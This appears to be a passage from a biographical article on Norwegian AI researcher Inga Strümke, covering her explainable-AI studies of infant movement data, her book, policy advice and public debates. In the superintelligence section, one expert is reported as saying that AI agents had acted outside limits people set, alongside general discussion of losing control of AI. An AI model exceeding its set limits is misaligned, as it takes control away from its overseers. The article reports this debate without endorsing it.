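The networks had fewer false alarms, but the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. A doctor who receives such a prediction would also want to know which movements it is based on, and Strümke's work addresses that question.

*Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection of Cerebral Palsy* (Pellano, Strümke and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, the method from the electrocardiogram work, with its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM). Both methods score how much each body point contributed to the model's prediction. CAM takes its weights directly from the network's last layer instead of calculating how sensitive the output is. Groos was a co-author, and the model was again an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined.

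Nobody knows the correct explanation of a neural network's prediction, so the team could not simply count errors. They measured two properties that a good explanation should have. The first is faithfulness: disturbing the points that the explanation ranks as important should change the prediction a lot, and disturbing the others should change it little. The second is stability: a tiny change in the movement should not produce a very different explanation. A common measure of stability is

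max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / ‖(x − x′)/x‖

where x is the original input, x′ a slightly disturbed copy, and e and e′ the explanations for the two. It compares the relative change in the explanation with the relative change in the input and takes the worst case over many disturbed copies, so lower is better. The team used versions based on the speed of the body points, on the bones between them and on the network's internal activations. They kept the disturbances small enough to preserve the character of the infants' movements.

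Both methods picked out body points that influenced the predictions, and both were robust to small disturbances. Grad-CAM was clearly more stable on the measure based on change in speed, while CAM was more stable on those based on bones and internal activations. Neither was consistently better across the individual networks in the ensemble, so the study gives no general reason to prefer one.

A method that returned the same explanation for every infant would be perfectly stable but useless, so stability has to be measured together with faithfulness. However, in an earlier study of everyday movements, *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen had found that faithfulness could be an unreliable measure for some networks.

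In *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP* (2025), Tempel, Ihlen and colleagues, with Strümke as last author, tested SHAP, which applies Shapley values to single predictions. They used the infant data and a large public collection of recordings of adults performing 60 kinds of action. The team altered the network rather than the movements, by changing its learned weights for the connections between body points. They did this for the points that SHAP had ranked as important and, for comparison, for randomly chosen points. Altering the weights of the important points had a larger effect on accuracy in both sets of data, as it should if SHAP had identified them correctly.

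This is a fairer use of Shapley values than the feature selection Strümke criticised in 2021, because the team checked the ranking by experiment instead of relying on the axioms to justify it. However, random points are an easy comparison to beat. *Choose Your Explanation* (2024), by Tempel, Strümke and colleagues, compared SHAP with Grad-CAM and concluded that they complement each other, because SHAP gives more detail about the input and Grad-CAM is faster.

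In another 2025 paper, *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection*, Pellano, Strümke and colleagues changed the speed and angles of selected body parts and observed how the network's predicted risk changed. The speed of the arms, hips and legs affected the prediction most, and the angles affected it less. This could suggest new signs for doctors to look for, but so far it describes only the network, and the researchers call for clinical validation.

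None of these studies shows that the explanations help doctors. Testing that would require clinicians to assess infants with and without the explanations. The evidence for the predictions is also limited, because the test included only 21 affected infants. The true share of affected infants that the method would identify could plausibly lie anywhere between 48% and 89%.

The results apply only to high-risk infants, because the share of flagged infants who have cerebral palsy depends on how common the condition is. The scores in Strümke's doctoral work similarly depended on how common a signal was. About two in every 1,000 children have cerebral palsy. If the method worked equally well on 10,000 ordinary infants, it would identify about 14 of the 20 affected ones and wrongly flag roughly 590 others. Only about 2% of the flagged infants would have the condition, compared with 68% in the test.

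### A second post at Norsk Regnesentral

Strümke has been a Senior Research Scientist II at Norsk Regnesentral (NR) since 2026. The "II" means that the post is part-time, for someone whose main job is elsewhere. According to NR's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), such research posts are 10% to 20% of full time.

The same annual report lists six people in these posts at the start of 2026, and the staff lists for 1 January also name six researchers with "II" in their titles. Strümke is not among them, but NR's website listed her with the title by 13 March, so she probably started between those dates. The website also shows the title beside interviews from before she joined, such as *#DigitalKjepphest 3* (Strumke and Melkild, 2023) and *Ekspertkommentar på tv2.no artikkel* (Strumke, 2024), which can make it seem that she has been there for years.

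Strümke had long known people at Norsk Regnesentral (NR). NTNU lists two opinion pieces from 2020 on discrimination by algorithms that she wrote with Anders Løland, now one of the heads of NR's department for statistical modelling and machine learning. NR is a partner in the Norwegian Open AI Lab. With the University of Oslo and the research organisation SINTEF, it also leads TRUST, a national centre for trustworthy AI set up in 2025.

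It is unclear what Strümke works on at NR, but NR's research overlaps with hers. A 2026 paper by Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, listed in Norsk Regnesentral's *Publications*, uses Shapley values to divide a model's uncertainty among its input features. For a model that makes several predictions at once, the method also separates a feature's effect on the uncertainty of each prediction from its effect on how the predictions depend on one another.

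The list also contains a newspaper article of 6 November 2026 that Strümke wrote with other members of a government committee on AI in higher education. Its inclusion suggests that she was still connected with NR that autumn. NTNU remains her main employer. She was an associate professor there in February 2026, according to a list of signatories to an appeal by Forbrukerrådet, the Norwegian Consumer Council. That is the latest dated record of her title, so she may have been promoted later in the year.

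## The book, public debate and advisory work, 2019 to 2026

Strümke was already explaining science to the public when she finished her doctorate. The University of Bergen gave her an outreach prize in 2019, and she wrote numerous essays and appeared on national radio and television, according to the talk announcement from Oslo Big Data Day. Her early outreach also included the podcast of the Norwegian Council for Digital Ethics.

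She then wrote columns for the weekly newspaper *Morgenbladet*, and the titles NTNU lists show her subject shifting towards AI. Four of the five columns from 2021 were about physics and energy, including teleportation and nuclear fusion, and one was about AI. In 2022, five of eight were about AI, including one on the system that a Google engineer had come to believe was conscious. Both columns from 2023 were about language models.

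By then she was writing more often for the daily *Aftenposten*, usually about politics. Her 2023 articles there include "Regulating artificial intelligence is painful, difficult and necessary" and, with Aksel Braanen Sterri, "Norway needs a technology minister". When Norway got a digitalisation minister later that year, she wrote that the post could make a difference this time.

### *Maskiner som tenker*

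The publisher, Kagge Forlag, proposed the book to Strümke, and she agreed to write it after some assurances that it would not be a waste of time, according to *The danger of AI is that it's so good*, a September 2024 interview in Norwegian SciTech News. She saw it as a chance to get a proper overview of the field. She spent six months writing it and another three revising it with the publisher. The book was launched in Trondheim on 8 May 2023.

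The subtitle translates as "The secrets of algorithms and the road to artificial intelligence". The book recounts the history of the technology and explains how it works. It covers the first chess computers, self-driving cars, and the disputes over data surveillance and ChatGPT, according to the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. It requires no technical background. *Superkrefter til glede og besvær* (Fosse, 2024) reviews it together with a book on AI in medicine by Ishita Barua, Strümke's co-author in *Aftenposten*. The review opens by comparing a debate for or against AI to one for or against the tide.

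By the spring of 2024, the book had been on the Norwegian Booksellers Association's bestseller list for a year, almost as long as it had been out. Norwegian SciTech News puts its readership in the tens of thousands. A Swedish edition appeared in 2023, followed by German and Japanese editions in 2024. The English edition, *Machines That Think* (SAP Press), has 255 pages, and NetGalley gives its publication date as 28 January 2026.

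The book won the 2023 Brage Prize in non-fiction for adults, as its English publisher states and NORLA (2023), an organisation that promotes Norwegian literature abroad, confirms. It was Strümke's first book and one of four nominees in the category. The jury called it easy to understand and praised its "solid historical overview", according to Kagge Forlag's *Inga Strümke og Anne Sverdrup-Thygeson nominert til Brageprisen*.

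### The communication award and advice to the government

The Research Council of Norway gave Strümke its communication award for 2023, choosing her from a record 41 nominees. The jury described her as "a highly active communicator" who reaches many people about a complex subject. It also praised her for combining academic knowledge with a commitment to the debate about AI's effects on society. In a recorded speech quoted by NTNU, she said that making research accessible is as important as the research itself, and that she worried about the harm her own field could do.

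In September 2023 the government announced that it would spend one billion kroner on research into AI and its consequences. Strümke and her NTNU colleague John Krogstie joined the expert group that advised the Research Council on how to use the money. The group produced two notes that year. The first proposed three main themes: trust, responsibility and creativity. According to NTNU, it also called for both interdisciplinary and targeted research. The themes set a direction, but almost any AI project could fit under one of them, so the note did not settle which projects should get the money. The second note dealt with general measures.

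In June 2023 Strümke also gave a short introduction to AI in Trondheim, where Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre hosted the launch of work on a new national digitalisation strategy. "We have artificial intelligence in our pockets and use it without knowing it," she told the audience, according to NTNU's *Kick-off new national digitalisation strategy* (2023). Later that year she and three co-authors argued in the online newspaper *Altinget* that the prime minister should be responsible for AI.

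At a conference held by the Office of the Auditor General in November 2024, she proposed that Norway should have a system for receiving new technologies that could disrupt society. She also proposed that it build its own digital infrastructure to depend less on the large technology companies.

### Television, video clips and a stage show

In the 2024 programme *AI på liv och död* ("AI, a matter of life and death"), the Swedish broadcaster SVT followed Strümke behind the scenes with the military and to a robot lab at Meta. She said in the programme that people have built systems that sometimes understand us better than we understand ourselves. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK also showed it, with her name in the title.

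She also presents *Ukens Aiki* ("Aiki of the week"), a series of short videos for NTNU. The second came out in August 2023 and the 25th in August 2024, a rate of about one every two weeks. Several are about laws and international declarations. Others explain her own research to a general audience, including one about using SHAP to become "AI detectives".

In April 2025 she made her debut as an actor in the stage show *Mennesket og maskinen* ("The human and the machine").

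### Recommendations, elections and the AI Act

The September 2024 interview is the fullest account of her views from that period, and much of it concerns ordinary entertainment. Services such as TikTok and YouTube record what people watch and use this to choose what to show them next. She said the recommendations are so good that people cannot resist them, and called this "worse than coercion".

That claim is hard to defend literally, because anyone can close an app. But she also made the more modest point that nearly everyone has consented to the data collection by clicking a button that makes it legal, and notices only later that they have been watching for much longer than they intended. She hardly used social media herself, apart from Instagram. In June 2024 she had appeared on NRK's morning news in an item about asking people to consider deleting Facebook.

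Her second concern was elections. She said that influencing a campaign once required a large organisation, but now it only takes enough computers. She described a Russian strategy of bombarding people with conflicting information until they get tired and stop caring, which helps politicians with simple messages. She had not yet decided whether this was completely new.

Two years later she set out a more definite theory in a speech on 22 October 2026, which Akademikerne, a Norwegian trade union confederation, has published. She said that democracy had always relied on friction, meaning that some actions require time, skill or labour. Persuasion was limited by the number of people available to do it. Language models can now do it too, and she said research shows that they are better at it than humans. She added that personalised content lets everyone live with the description of reality they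 like best, so the single public debate has split into hundreds of thousands that nobody can follow.

As an example, she said that many political accounts on X had become inactive after Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centres. If the two events were connected, many of those accounts were probably automated. That would support her claim that propaganda has become cheap, but would not show how many people the propaganda had persuaded.

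These concerns help explain her support for the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The law sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some, such as systems that manipulate people's behaviour, and sets strict rules for others, such as those in health care, recruitment and the courts. It leaves low-risk uses, such as spam filters, mostly unregulated.

Strümke told Norwegian SciTech News that she was "not a fan of regulation for regulation's sake". She compared the law to traffic rules, without which everyone could drive as fast as they liked until something went badly wrong. To the objection that looser rules could give China or the United States an advantage, she replied that nobody can prevent this, but that American states already had dozens of AI rules of their own. Other countries also tend to follow the EU, as they did with its privacy law and its standard for charging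 cables.

It is less clear how much the law would do about the recommendations that worry her most. A video service that is very good at guessing what people like does not necessarily manipulate them in the legal sense. She claimed only that the new rules could make it harder to use personal data to keep people in front of a screen.

Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its legislation as a member of the European Economic Area. The AI Act does not apply there automatically and needs a Norwegian law to take effect. The government sent a draft law out for consultation in June 2025, aiming to bring it into force in late summer 2026.

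### The dispute over superintelligence

Strümke has long been sceptical of warnings that AI will take over the world. In the announcement from her PwC period, she wrote that "we don't need to worry" about this and should instead worry about how we share and use data. In 2023 the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* interviewed her about Max Tegmark, a Swedish-American physicist who campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, under a headline that described him as brilliant but with the wrong focus. In November that year, the news site Forskning.no summarised her view that fear is a distraction.

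In 2024 she and Anders Løland of Norsk Regnesentral extended the argument in the business newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv*. In the title, they asked whether Silicon Valley talks about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to hide the problems AI causes today.

One objection is that attention is limited, so time spent on hypothetical disasters leaves less for discrimination, surveillance and other existing harms. Another is that the companies benefit from the warnings. Neither shows that the warnings are false. A company can benefit from saying something true, and a distant danger can deserve some attention even when there are more immediate ones.

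Strümke has discussed the question with people who disagree with her. In November 2023 she took part in a podcast on the dangers and possibilities of AI with Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who considers the risk of extinction serious. In May 2024 she was a guest on an episode of NRK's *Debatten* about whether AI could be the end of humanity.

The dispute became much more prominent in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with human lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10% (Resvoll, *Kan KI utslette oss?*, 2026). Støre said the government would have intervened if three leaders of arms companies had warned that they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*,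 2026).

Resvoll also interviewed Norwegian experts. Kristian Wold of the non-profit Tryggere KI ("Safer AI") made the case for concern. That summer, AI agents had already acted outside the limits people set for them. If such systems become much more intelligent but remain hard to control, they could do enormous damage. Wold could not say how this would happen, and compared it to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, because anyone who could predict all of Carlsen's moves would be as good as him.

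Michael Riegler, a professor at OsloMet who has written several papers with Strümke, did not believe AI would cause extinction. He pointed out that the estimates vary widely and rest on weak data, and that people who build AI are not necessarily experts on the disasters they predict. He still thought the risks deserved to be taken seriously.

Wold's chess comparison answers part of this, because being unable to predict Carlsen's moves is no reason to expect to beat him. But people are confident that Carlsen would beat them because he has a long record of beating others, and a superintelligent machine has no such record. The comparison therefore explains why the danger could be real, but not how likely it is.

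France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, also suspects the companies' motives. He said that the American companies want regulation because it would slow down their competitors, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel*. That motive cannot explain all the warnings. The same article quotes Yoshua Bengio, a professor and one of the world's leading AI researchers, as saying that people like him had expected this for a long time. Coxon had given up his job before he spoke out.

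### How reliable can language models be?

Another disagreement is about systems that companies already use. In August 2026, Strümke debated John Markus Lervik, the founder of the software company Cognite, at the political festival Arendalsuka. She insisted that language models are probabilistic, meaning that they choose their words partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. Lervik argued that a company can remove the uncertainty by having the model fetch its answers from the company's own controlled data. Strümke replied that the system would still be probabilistic.

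On 14 August, Ruud (2026) replied directly to Strümke in *Strümke har rett om språkmodellen, men overdriver*. Ruud runs the company PowerAI and so has a commercial interest in the question. He agreed with Strümke about the model but thought Lervik was closer to the truth about what businesses actually use, which is a model with other software around it.

His example is a question about how much a customer called Hansen owes. The model should interpret the question and start a search in the accounting system, which returns 143,762 kroner, rather than produce the number itself. The amount will then be the same every time, though the wording of the answer may vary. He feared that Strümke's warning would make Norwegian managers afraid of a useful technology.

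This removes one source of error, but the model still has to choose the right search. If there are two customers called Hansen and it picks the wrong one, the answer will be an exact figure for the wrong person. If it chooses correctly 99% of the time, about ten out of 1,000 questions will get a wrong answer that looks as trustworthy as the others. Ruud acknowledged that a search can find the wrong document and that a model can misread the right one, and he wanted a human to make the final decision when the consequences are serious enough.

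In practice, Strümke and Ruud disagree less than their debate suggested. Strümke is right that a probabilistic part remains, but its effect depends on what the rest of the system allows it to do, as Ruud argued. Whether the result is good enough depends on how often errors occur and how much harm they do, and neither gave figures for this.

Strümke doubts the systems' reliability but still considers them capable. Digi.no quoted her in the headline of a July 2026 interview as saying that AI agents are far better than most master's students. A system can do better work than most students on average and still make mistakes that are hard to predict.

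### Her position in 2026

In February 2026 Strümke signed an appeal by the Norwegian Consumer Council, Forbrukerrådet. The other signatories included Amnesty International Norway, Save the Children, the trade union confederation LO and the Norwegian Council for Digital Ethics. Riegler and Marija Slavkovik, Strümke's co-author on the social dilemma paper, were among the 34 individuals who signed. It is hard to tell from a joint appeal where her own views differ from those of the other signatories.

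On 1 October Akademikerne announced that she had won its 200,000-kroner prize, Akademikerprisen. The jury's leader, Håkon Skard, said she had helped to move the debate from industry hype and popular fear towards critical understanding (Rognsvåg, 2026, *KI-forsker Inga Strümke får Akademikerprisen*).

Strümke used the occasion to argue for independent research. She said that most frontier research now happens behind closed doors, and that the public mainly learns what the companies choose to reveal or what former employees say when they warn of an existential threat. The 2024 article dealt with why Silicon Valley talks about superintelligence, whereas her concern here was that outsiders lack the information to judge such claims.

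She made her strongest statement about control in her acceptance speech three weeks later. Humans built the digital world, she said, and have now made a technology native to it, so it is probably only a matter of time before "we are no longer masters of that house". She also asked what would become of researchers if machines could discover entirely new things about reality, and whether knowledge is valuable because people can use it or because people have it.

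So her position has moved, but not as far as Wold's or Hubinger's. She did not predict extinction, which goes further than losing control of the digital world. She also repeated her older view that the system in which the technology operates is frightening, not the technology itself. By this she meant, among other things, that AI concentrates power and money, and that Norway has no influence on its global development. The social dilemma paper made a similar argument in 2021, blaming the pressures on developers and companies more than the individuals.

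Her view has changed most clearly on how much time there is. In the announcement from her PwC years, she wrote that "we can definitely play it right". In October 2026, she said she felt there was little room left for making mistakes or waiting to see what happens.
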